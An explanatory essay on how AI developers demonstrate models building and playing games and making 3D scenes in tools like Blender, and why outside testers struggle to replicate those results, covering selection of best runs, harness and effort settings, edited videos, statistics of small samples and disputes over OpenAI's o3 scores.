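# Testing AI on games and 3D modelling tools, and why developers' demonstrations are hard to replicate

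## What a demonstration, a benchmark and a replication each claim

AI developers usually introduce a new model with samples of its work, and in 2025 and 2026 many of those samples were video games and 3D scenes. The model builds a game from a written request, plays an existing game, or operates a 3D program such as Blender. When other people try the same thing, some get a worse result, and others get the same result but disagree with the developer about what it shows.

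When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran an advert that, according to Creative Bloq, shows the AI turning a drawing of a rocket into a Blender model and putting it into a game. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the demonstration clips on its launch page as edited excerpts. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, tried Blender with the same AI. His *Using Blender with coding agents on macOS* gives the whole prompt (one sentence requesting a pelican riding a bicycle), the setting (medium effort), the time the job took (2 minutes 39 seconds) and the finished picture, in which the pelican grips the handlebars with its wings.

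Willison asked for a pelican, not a rocket, so his result can't be used to confirm or refute the advert. A reader with the same software can repeat his run in a few minutes, which nobody can do with an advert. But one good scene, whether of a pelican or a rocket, doesn't show how often Astra produces a good one.

### The system under test

"Astra" is a loose name for what produced either picture. The *model* is the trained network that a developer releases. An *agent* is a model that acts repeatedly through tools and receives the results of its actions. The *harness*, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model. It provides the model's tools, inputs and memory, and runs the loop that calls the model repeatedly.

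Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a 2025 project in which David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, had the company's Claude model play *Pokémon Red* on a public video stream. On each turn, the harness sends the model a picture of the screen. The model writes a short paragraph, for instance that it has met a wild Zubat and should flee to save its resources, and chooses a button, which the harness then presses. The model receives nothing between pictures, so it does not see the character walk or bump into a tree. Claude read pixel art poorly, so Hershey added an overlay to help it interpret the game world and a way to read facts from the game's memory. Anyone who runs the same model on the same game without those aids is testing a different agent.

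*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Willison ran one prompt, for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, at each of Astra's effort levels. He thought the drawing at the maximum level was "really good", but at every lower level the model did not reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame. Developers tend to publish results from the highest effort levels. OpenAI's scores for Astra are the best achieved at any effort level, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives benchmark results only at the "xhigh" setting. A user on a lower setting will probably get somewhat worse results.

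A long game runs to thousands of turns, but a model can take into account only a limited amount of text and images at once, called its *context window*. As the window fills, the harness can apply *compaction*, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary or state from which the agent continues. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. At Astra's launch, it offered an experimental alternative in its coding harness, Codex, that keeps notes across windows and lets the model search the old ones. Agents can also lose information through bad note-keeping. Claude once deleted all its notes on a cave in *Pokémon Red* because it falsely believed it had already found the way through.

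These details can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments run by the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

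### Once, how often, and better than what

Someone who publishes a result may be claiming that it has happened once, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one model does better than another. Readers easily confuse these claims, which need quite different evidence.

A *vendor demonstration* is a result that a developer publishes to show what its own model can do. It can show that something has happened once, and a single run is enough for that, provided that outsiders can see what went into it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI released trailers for a racing game and a diving game. The model had worked on them over millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), with a ready-made set of instructions for web games and generic follow-up prompts such as "fix the bug". OpenAI also put the games online, so people could play them and check whether they worked as well as the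 trailers suggested. It did not publish the transcripts or the number of attempts. In a Hacker News discussion, *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), a user called bgirard, who had built his own game with older models and wanted to compare, wished that OpenAI would share the full conversation and the token counts. He asked whether the work had taken three prompts and ten million tokens, or thirty prompts and a hundred million.

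How much a person contributed also matters. OpenAI's *How to build games with Astra* presents Void Explorer, a space game with 2,048 star systems and more than 10,000 planets, through a "gameplay supercut" and a few of the prompts. The game's maker describes Astra as good at turning their ideas into gameplay and art direction. This is decent evidence that a capable person working with Astra can make such a game, but much weaker evidence of what Astra makes on its own. OpenAI's *Paper Glider*, a smaller flying game built with GPT-5.6, comes with its initial prompt, so anyone can at least try the first step.

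To claim a success rate, a tester has to fix the tasks and the number of runs beforehand, count every run, including failures, and have a rule for what counts as success. A gallery of demos does not provide this information, however many it includes. OpenAI discloses in the notes to *GPT-5 Coding Examples* (2025) that it selected those demos to show the model's strengths, so readers cannot infer a success rate from them.

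Benchmarks count successes against the total number of attempts. Willison (2026) names their parts. A *task* is one specific challenge. A *config* is the model together with whatever else the tester varies, such as the system prompt or the harness. A *run* is a record of one config attempting one task, and a *grader* scores it. A score therefore applies to the whole config rather than to the model alone. EconoTimes' *VibePrevisBench Tests Coding Agents With 242 Blender Scene Tasks* describes a benchmark of this kind for 3D work. Of its 242 tasks, 94 start from scripts, 39 from photographs, 23 from existing scenes and 86 from reference videos. The grader runs the agent's code again and compares the scene with hidden facts about features such as layout, actions and camera, so a scene that only looks good does not pass.

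Repeating one prompt many times measures the success rate for that prompt only, so a tester who wants to say something about Blender in general needs many different scenes as well as many runs. Results from SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs without their source code, show how much success can vary between tasks. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96%. The actual figure is lower because the model solves some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

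People who build benchmarks disagree somewhat about how far a score generalises beyond the benchmark's own tasks. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, holds that, barring outright cheating, a high score safely shows that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, and that people go wrong when they expect more. His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts this but doubts that anyone can say which tasks count as "like" those in the benchmark. He would have predicted that AI able to answer graduate-level science questions would have far larger economic effects than it did. Both points seem right, and a demonstration is weaker evidence on both counts because it offers only one task to generalise from.

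A comparison needs two rates, measured on the same tasks under conditions similar enough that the model is the main difference. Most comparisons that circulate after a launch don't meet this standard. The Decoder reports on users who compare models by giving each the same prompt for a 3D game; one found that Claude Opus 5 built a Roman siege engine with more working parts than those of two rival models. Willison (2026) describes a similar test in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*. He gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a prompt that Claude Fable 5 had already used to build a game about thieving raccoons, and it produced what he called "a much better game". He may well be right about those two games, but he had only one from each model. "Ultra" is also a mode in which Sol delegates much of the work to sub-agents, and a separate image model supplied the textures, so the comparison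 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Sol itself.

Dylan Castillo's study of the pelican test, which Willison describes, shows what a more reliable comparison requires. Willison has long asked new models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and people had begun to wonder whether developers were training models for it. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, producing 1,008 drawings, which two further models helped to evaluate. The models drew pelicans no better than other animals, and bicycles no better than other vehicles. GLM-5.2's first pelican on a bicycle had caught Castillo's eye, and he might have reported the opposite result from that drawing alone, but across the whole set the model's advantage on that pairing was small and not statistically significant.

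Developers' score tables call for the same caution. OpenAI compares Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and notes that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so it leads whichever harness Opus used, but the size of the lead is less certain.

### When a replication fails

A *replication* is an attempt by someone else to obtain the published result under the published conditions. One success independently supports the claim that the result happened once, and several suggest that the success rate is not tiny. "Failed to replicate" is harder to interpret, because people use the phrase for three different situations.

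Sometimes a tester cannot complete a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 75% on an earlier ARC test, a set of abstract puzzles. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, quotes Mike Knoop of the ARC team, who tried in 2025 to test o3 at its high setting. The requests kept timing out, and fewer than half the tasks had returned any result when the team had used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus counted this against OpenAI. His complaint is fair as to access and cost, but the failed test is weak evidence in either direction about o3's ability on the puzzles. A timeout does not show that the model would have answered wrongly, and the tasks that did return results may well be the easier ones, since a model that thinks for longer is more likely to run out of time.

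In other cases the tester gets a result, but a worse one than the developer showed. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o in 2024 included a 3D example in which the model drew several consistent views of one object. In a thread on the company's forum, *How to reproduce 3D synthesis example from 4O press release?*, a user who entered the same prompts describes getting fussier images with the wrong logo and text, and a different object in each view. A second user also kept failing and wondered whether OpenAI had released the feature yet. If it had not, this case belongs with the tests that nobody could run, and outside testers can't always tell the two apart.

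Even with the right system, a tester may get a worse result because of bad luck or weak *elicitation*, the use of prompts, settings and tools to bring out the best a model can do. If a system succeeds one time in ten and its runs are independent, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). The chance of seeing only failures doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th attempt. A few failures are therefore strong evidence against a claim that the system does a task reliably, but almost no evidence against a claim that it did the task once. A developer who made only the second claim may be telling the truth even if nearly everyone who tries the prompt gets a worse result.

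A tester can also get the same result but interpret it differently. ARC Prize measured Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called the result a step change, but R&D World reports that it also cautioned that such a score does not prove artificial general intelligence, because the test's environments are bounded and deterministic, while much of the world is open-ended. People can accept these numbers and still disagree about what the test measures, and more runs will not settle that disagreement.

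### Why games and 3D software

Hershey tested Claude on Pokémon because he wanted to see how it handles work over a very long period. Many steps in a game depend on one another, so an early mistake affects later steps. One of Claude's more promising runs ended because it did not work out that it had to talk to a character called Bill, and it went round in circles from then on. Hershey could have programmed a route through the game for Claude to follow, but that would have tested how well it followed instructions, which he already knew it was good at. Claude never finished the game in those early runs, but Hershey still regarded the project as a success because he could watch how each new model got stuck and whether it got itself out.

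Scenes and games also produce visible results, so a viewer needs no training to notice that a pelican has both legs on one side of a bicycle, or that a spaceship does not turn when the player steers. Unlike the exam questions that make up many older benchmarks, these tasks require the model to repeatedly choose its own next step, with no list of answers to pick from.

The main objection is that these may be skills nobody needs. Burnham has some sympathy with this. He criticises tests built on something random that AI systems happen to fail, because he would learn only about a "random niche" if a system passed. The objection applies less to Blender than to Pokémon, since people pay for 3D scenes.

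The reply is that odd tasks are useful because developers have less reason to train for them. Burnham says models have made only halting progress on Epoch's chess-puzzle benchmark. He reasons that a general-purpose reasoner able to solve very hard mathematics should also be able to work through a chess puzzle, and that if it cannot, its ability is narrower than its mathematics scores suggest. The test has to stay fairly obscure for this to work, and he thinks the ARC tests drew enough attention for developers to optimise for them somewhat. This argument is therefore stronger for an unfamiliar game than for *Pokémon Red*, which was nearly thirty years old when Claude played it and whose gym leaders Claude could already name in order.

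Adamczewski is not fully persuaded. He suggests that the ability to generalise may be many separate abilities, and that skill at a newly released video game might reveal little about how a model would do as an office temp. Burnham proposes keeping hidden benchmarks for both kinds of task and checking whether the scores rise together. He admits that even this could mislead, since a developer might happen to have bought training material that closely resembles one of the hidden tests.

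## Why a published run is usually better than a typical one

A language model's output is partly random. The same prompt can give a good Blender scene on one run and a broken one on the next, so a developer who needs a good video can repeat the prompt until a good scene appears. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is about 88%. Someone who sees only the successful run can't tell whether the model succeeds 10% of the time or every time.

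Selection has a similar effect when every run produces something usable and the results differ only in quality. If a developer makes k scenes from one prompt and publishes the best, that scene will on average be better than k/(k + 1) of the scenes the model would make from the prompt. The best of four is better than 80% of them, and the best of 20 is better than about 95%. This isn't dishonest, since most people who make several pictures show the best one.

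The selection can also happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain scene 1% of the time and 1,000 people each try it once. About ten will succeed, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 0.004%. If the ten post their scenes and the others post nothing, readers see ten genuine first attempts and no failures. Collections of posts then add another round of selection. eChai's *This is GPT-6 Astra*, a page of builders' posts on a site for start-up founders, states that it is "collecting the best of it".

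The formula is most accurate for repeated runs of one prompt, which is how demonstrations are usually produced. Across a mixed set of tasks, retries help less than it predicts, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on SRE-Bench showed, but they can still remove most of the failures. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

### Working once and working every time

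A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four runs, but only a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k runs succeed is p^k.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 easy prompts in families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The strict score requires a model to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

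The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success per family was enough. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so compounding alone can produce a drop of about this size. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model in the September showcases, had the top strict score, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

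The weaker models are more relevant to demonstrations. Across twelve representative models, the lenient score ranged from 98.5% to 100%, and the strict score from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who saw only one correct answer per family from each model would have thought the models were nearly equal.

These models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than the 85.8% suggests, because Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, much as developers select successes for a launch page. They started from social-media posts of embarrassing errors, and kept a new question only if at least one of five older models failed it at least once in four runs. They also required that a failure have "Shock Value". The gap between the two scores is more informative than the 85.8% itself, because both scores come from the same questions.

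The test also leaves out tools and long tasks, so it doesn't measure reliability in Blender. Its results still give a reason for concern there, because an agent that builds a scene has to look at its own renders to find mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

The measure that matters depends on who is using the model. An artist who can make ten scenes and keep one can usually work with a model that succeeds only sometimes. A company that puts the model in an automated process, where nobody checks each result, needs it to succeed nearly every time, which a demonstration can't show.

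### How little a few runs say

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing the puzzle game cost $571. If this was the only attempt, it is weak evidence of how often Astra would finish. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 5% chance of finishing on its only try, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one run rules out only rates below 5%. If someone picked the run as the one success from up to 20 attempts, it would rule out only rates below about 0.26%, the value of p at which the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^20, equals 5%.

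The same reasoning applies to testers who report failures. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate p still compatible with the result is the one at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%. This is 63% for three failures and 26% for ten.

| Result | True success rates still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 5% or more |
| 5 successes in 5 runs | 55% or more |
| 59 successes in 59 runs | 95% or more |
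| No success in 1 run | 95% or less |
| No success in 3 runs | 63% or less |
| No success in 10 runs | 26% or less |

Three failed attempts are too few to conclude that a demonstration was fake, or even to rule out that the model succeeds more often than it fails. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, a developer has a 30% chance of success on the first attempt, and a tester has about a one in three chance of failing three times in a row. Both results are plausible even if the developer and the tester used exactly the same system.

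These limits hold only if the tester reports every run. Testers also choose which runs to publish, because an absurd failure attracts more attention than a dull success. A tester who posts the worst of ten scenes misleads readers about as much as a developer who posts the best.

Long games make proper samples expensive. At $571 each, ten runs of *Portal* would cost nearly $6,000, and the 59 straight successes needed to support a claim of 95% reliability would cost about $34,000. Price is a much weaker reason to keep samples small for short jobs in Blender. Simon Willison's pelican took 2 minutes 39 seconds, so he could have made ten in under half an hour.

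### What OpenAI showed with Astra

The launch advert is the least useful of OpenAI's Astra showcases as evidence. Creative Bloq describes it as staged, with a nod to *Put That There*, a pioneering MIT project in which people gave a computer spoken commands. In the advert, Astra orders beef and rice for dinner while it works on its rocket game. The advert shows what OpenAI wants people to imagine doing with the product, so it isn't reliable as a record of a run.

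OpenAI's more specific examples, listed in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), include a 3D city scene made in the game engine Unity and an animated car transmission made in Blender and the engineering program FreeCAD. In another demonstration, Astra models a house in Blender and turns it into an Unreal Engine 5 scene that a client could walk through.

OpenAI notes on its launch page that the clips are edited excerpts and that the times it gives are the elapsed times of the demonstration runs. This helps viewers avoid judging speed from the clips. But OpenAI attaches the note to a claim about how fast Astra does everyday chores, and it is unclear whether the note also covers the Blender and game clips.

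OpenAI's customer story *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes closest to giving a success rate. It describes a games start-up building three themed prototypes from one "grey box", a rough version of a game with plain shapes in place of finished art. OpenAI says that most worked on the first take. If "most" refers to the three prototypes, it presumably means two, and two successes in three are compatible with a true rate as low as about 14%. The 50% cut in manual fixes is relative to the previous model, so readers can't tell how many fixes remained.

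### What counts as one prompt

Many users who tried Astra in its first weeks describe their results as "one-shot", meaning they came from a single prompt. In *Astra in Action*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports making a clone of the arcade game *Marble Madness* from one prompt in about 20 minutes. Another got a dungeon game of about 600 lines from one prompt in about 40 minutes, and posted the prompt.

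The prompt is a specification in 13 numbered sections. It lists eight spells with their costs and ranges, sets the size of each dungeon floor, fixes the order in which the game resolves a turn, and ends with the tests that the finished game should pass. The user had drawn on an older game with tens of thousands of lines of code. The new game did come from one prompt, and the result is still impressive, but that prompt contains a great deal of design work that a one-sentence request wouldn't. People who try to repeat a "one-shot" demonstration with a short prompt of their own are therefore running a different test.

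People can also select the best of several prompt wordings. Someone who tries five wordings four times each and publishes the best result has made 20 attempts, even though the published prompt ran only four times. People also choose which tasks to show. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, finds Astra exceptionally strong at image and rendering tasks, and notes that graphical tasks also make intuitive demonstrations for social media. Seeing many 3D scenes there may therefore give a better impression of the model than a random sample of office work would.

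Some people use "one-shot" even more loosely. One post in eChai's collection says that Astra "one-shots motion videos", but adds that the video took 14 minutes and two changes.

A model that looks unreliable alone can look excellent with a little supervision. If a model gets each step of a ten-step project right 80% of the time, it completes all ten without help only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If a person spots each mistake and asks for one more try, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole project about 66% of the time, with an average of about two corrections. A second retry at each step would raise the project's success rate to 92%. These figures generously assume that the person notices every mistake and that the model can undo it.

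OpenAI is fairly open about this kind of help in its account of the space game Void Explorer. The first concept pictures were too realistic for the maker's taste, and the next ones were too simple. The maker rejected the joined, rounded wings on one model of the ship, chose a new reference picture with four separate wings, and had Astra rebuild the ship in Blender. The descent from space to the ground took "a lot of iteration". OpenAI edited the published prompts for length and clarity and gives no total for prompts, hours or cost, so readers can't tell how many corrections the game needed.

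How much steering a project needs seems to depend heavily on its size. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (2026), Matt Shumer, who used the model before its public release, says that for everyday work he generally just asks for what he wants. For larger projects, including a *Grand Theft Auto*-like New York, he used what he calls a Manager Loop, in which one agent coordinates while another writes the code in a separate session. He reports substantial progress on New York, but also that ambitious runs use enormous numbers of tokens, need "lots of coordination" and can stop improving if the user hasn't set them up very carefully. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026), published a month before Astra's launch, similarly says that an AI-built game that looks original can take many expensive turns.

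### Cuts, speed and camera angle

Editing can make even a genuine recording of a single run misleading. Cutting out the waiting makes a slow agent look fast, and cutting out the failed steps makes it look more reliable. Labelling the changes helps, as with the recording posted by a user in the forum thread who had Astra make a pelican in Blender. Its name included "4x", presumably because it plays at four times the real speed.

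The best-known dispute over editing concerns a video Google released in December 2023, in which its new Gemini model seemed to watch a person's drawings and hand gestures and talk about them live. Google said in a note with the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It then confirmed to reporters that the model had worked from still frames and written prompts. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the team had made the video to inspire developers by showing what such products could look like. Both statements can be true, but most viewers had thought they were watching a recording of a live conversation.

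A 2024 video from the start-up Cognition drew a different complaint. It showed Devin, the company's coding agent, doing a job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, argued that Devin hadn't delivered what the client had asked for. He also said that some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself. He objected mainly to how Cognition described the run, so a longer or uncut video would not have resolved his complaint.

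Whoever makes a video of 3D work chooses where the camera goes, and that choice can hide faults. A flat figure can look solid from the front, and a room can be missing the wall behind the camera. The choice of route can hide faults in a game in the same way. Void Explorer's maker found that when the ship approached a planet at a shallow angle, the planet nearly disappeared while its terrain loaded. A video of steep approaches would not have shown this. OpenAI deserves some credit for putting the game online, because players can fly anywhere and look for faults that the video leaves out.

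### What users found

Early users' reports on Astra's 3D work are mostly enthusiastic. *首批GPT-6内测结果好离谱啊* (一水, 2026), a Chinese round-up of early testers' results, describes how Astra, in a single generation, rebuilt a house from the photographs in a property listing and made a promotional video. The tester admitted that some details were inaccurate. In another test, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each built a seaside villa in Blender. Fable produced the basic structure, while Astra added creases in the sofa, cups on the table, objects by the pool and plants in the distance.

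More detail doesn't necessarily make a scene more accurate. Anyone can find mistakes in a 3D model of a listing by comparing it with the photographs, but an imaginary villa has no original to check against, which makes it a flattering subject for a demonstration.

Shumer recommends Astra to almost anyone, but he still prefers Claude for visual assets and certain 3D tasks. In OpenAI's forum thread, one user complained that 20 minutes of thinking produced a terrible zoom control and an interface containing text about the prompt and the code. The user threw the whole turn away. Another replied that it usually works better to send back screenshots and ask for one small change at a time.

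These accounts show that Astra can make detailed scenes and playable games for people outside OpenAI, sometimes from one prompt and in under an hour. Hardly anyone reports how many attempts they made, so the accounts can't show how often Astra succeeds. People who get early access and post about it, and people annoyed enough to complain, are also unlikely to be typical users.

None of these users was trying to reproduce a scene that OpenAI had shown. Nobody can repeat Void Explorer exactly, because OpenAI published only some of the prompts, in edited form. For a simpler showcase, ten runs with the original prompt and settings would be enough to tell a scene that Astra makes nearly every time from one it makes one time in ten.

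### The developers' case

Developers can reasonably answer some of this criticism by pointing out that a demonstration of what is possible is useful to anyone who can make a few attempts and recognise a good one. A scene that succeeds one time in ten takes ten attempts on average, and if each attempt takes a few minutes, an artist who keeps the best one gets roughly what the video showed. Selection is part of ordinary creative work, so it would be odd to forbid it only to developers. This argument is weaker when attempts take longer or when the user can't easily see that a result is wrong. A user would notice a missing sofa immediately but might find a subtle collision bug only after an hour of play.

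Developers can also argue that a newcomer's first attempts understate what a model can do, and experienced users' accounts support this. Shumer says Astra is the first model with which he feels he can get very ambitious projects to work, given the right prompting and setup. Vaibhav Srivastav of OpenAI, in a post that eChai reproduces, advises people to revise their old prompts and instruction files because Astra follows instructions more closely than its predecessor did. A tester who reuses cautious rules written for an older model may therefore get an agent that keeps stopping to ask for approval.

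Void Explorer shows how much a good setup can involve. The game has named test scenes for orbit, descent and landing, so Astra could return to a problem without flying there each time. It also has a small interface that lets browser tests read the ship's state and check whether the terrain is ready. Astra used these tools to find and fix faults that a screenshot alone wouldn't reveal. Someone who types a one-line request and waits gives the model much less to work with, so a poor result is weak evidence of what a skilled user could get.

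A developer can excuse any failure by saying that the tester should have prompted better. Others can check this claim only if the developer publishes the setup, so that a newcomer can use it and count the results. Practice also introduces some selection, because people learn which requests a model handles well and stop making the others. Their success rate then rises even if the model would do no better on any particular task.

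## Whether the tester has the same system as the developer

Prompting and luck explain many disappointing results, but sometimes the tester has run a different system from the developer's. The developer may have used a version that it never released, or changed the model since. It may have set a higher reasoning effort, sampled more answers, worded the prompt differently or spent more on each task. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a tester's request may also go to a weaker model, because the safeguards redirect some requests.

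Differences like these don't always matter. On a simple enough test, developers' figures usually hold up.

### Scores that outsiders can repeat

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

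| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score, which measures how far that score would typically move by chance. For GPT-5, the result is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2, or about 0.55. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all eight were between −1 and 1. Epoch concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare.

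Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, but the average difference across all eight is only 0.7 points. The test covers only one benchmark and could easily miss a small bias, since a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. It is still good evidence that developers don't routinely inflate their scores by large amounts. Epoch found no sign that they had raised their scores through majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

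GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because so little can vary. The tester gives the model a question with four possible answers, and a short program checks the letter it picks. The model needs no tools, and no answer affects the next question. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports tests of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions that spread isn't statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. An agent that builds a Blender scene takes many dependent steps through tools, usually with no answer key at the end, so a tester has to match far more before expecting the developer's result.

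### OpenAI's o3

The best-known gap between an announced score and a later one involves OpenAI's o3 model, which the company showed in December 2024 and released in April 2025. OpenAI has long since released better models, but the case is still useful because outsiders learned more than usual about what had changed between the demonstration and the release.

One of the two disputed scores was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said on the December livestream that every model then available scored below 2%, while o3 had scored over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, rather than the computation used to train it. Epoch released its own results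 on 18 April 2025, in which the public o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

A gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors on tests of this size are only about 2 or 3 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more computation, or different questions (an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290). The questions alone probably don't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, which is about 16% of 290, so if the larger set kept nearly all the earlier problems, o3 would have scored above 10% without solving any new ones.

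BusinessGhana says the 25% was likely an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public one. It adds that OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December. Chen disclosed the condition when he announced the figure, though few viewers can have known how much the phrase covered.

The other score was on ARC-AGI-1, the abstract puzzles mentioned earlier, where the same outside organisation tested both versions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results for the December preview on 100 semi-private tasks. With 6 samples per task, the preview scored 75.7% at an estimated $26 per task. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked internally, but majority voting shows why extra samples can help. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly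 on each independent try, most of its answers over 25 tries will be right about 85% of the time.

In April, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 41% for the released o3 at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was different from the preview, that it was tuned for chat and other products, and that users could not get as much computation as the preview had. The released model also accepted images, which the preview did not. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but said it hadn't trained the released model directly on them. With so many changes, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each one affected the score.

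High effort might have closed part of the gap, but the high-effort test, which cost more than $50,000, was too incomplete to show whether it did. ARC Prize received answers to 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those were correct. o3's full score would have been about 30% if it had failed all the missing tasks and about 93% if it had solved them all. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard, partly because the missing tasks tended to be ones that lower-effort models also failed.

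Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI had released several models with o3 in the name and that none could reliably do what the livestream had shown. He put the best stable result at 56%, below the 61% he recalled from an MIT laboratory the previous November. He also pointed to o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% on FrontierMath and Epoch measured 11%. He wrote that nobody should take OpenAI's video presentations particularly seriously until the community has vetted them.

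The main reply is that ARC Prize ran the December test itself, so the ARC score had been vetted. The preview scored 75.7%, and a lower score from a different model doesn't change that. But Marcus was right that customers couldn't buy the model they had seen, and OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by giving the preview a different name.

His separate criticism of FrontierMath is that OpenAI had access to data its competitors lacked. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the benchmark's core, and Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it hadn't communicated the relationship clearly enough. By January 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Access to questions could make a score misleading even if every tester had the same model, so it doesn't help explain why the released o3 did worse.

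### Effort settings and the route to the model

A tester with the right version can still choose the wrong settings. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compares the GPT-6 Astra pelicans described earlier, drawn at five effort levels from low to max, with pelicans from three GPT-5.6 models. Willison thought that even Astra's low-effort drawing, which cost 9.55 cents, was better than any of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Changing the model therefore mattered more than changing the effort. Extra effort didn't always help, since he preferred Sol's drawing at the second-highest level to the one at the highest. The grid has one drawing per setting, so luck may account for some of the differences.

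Even when a tester chooses the right setting, it can fail to reach the model. Requests to a model go through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, and sometimes through several companies. Epoch AI used gpt-oss through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. Amazon's hosting service did not receive the effort setting correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

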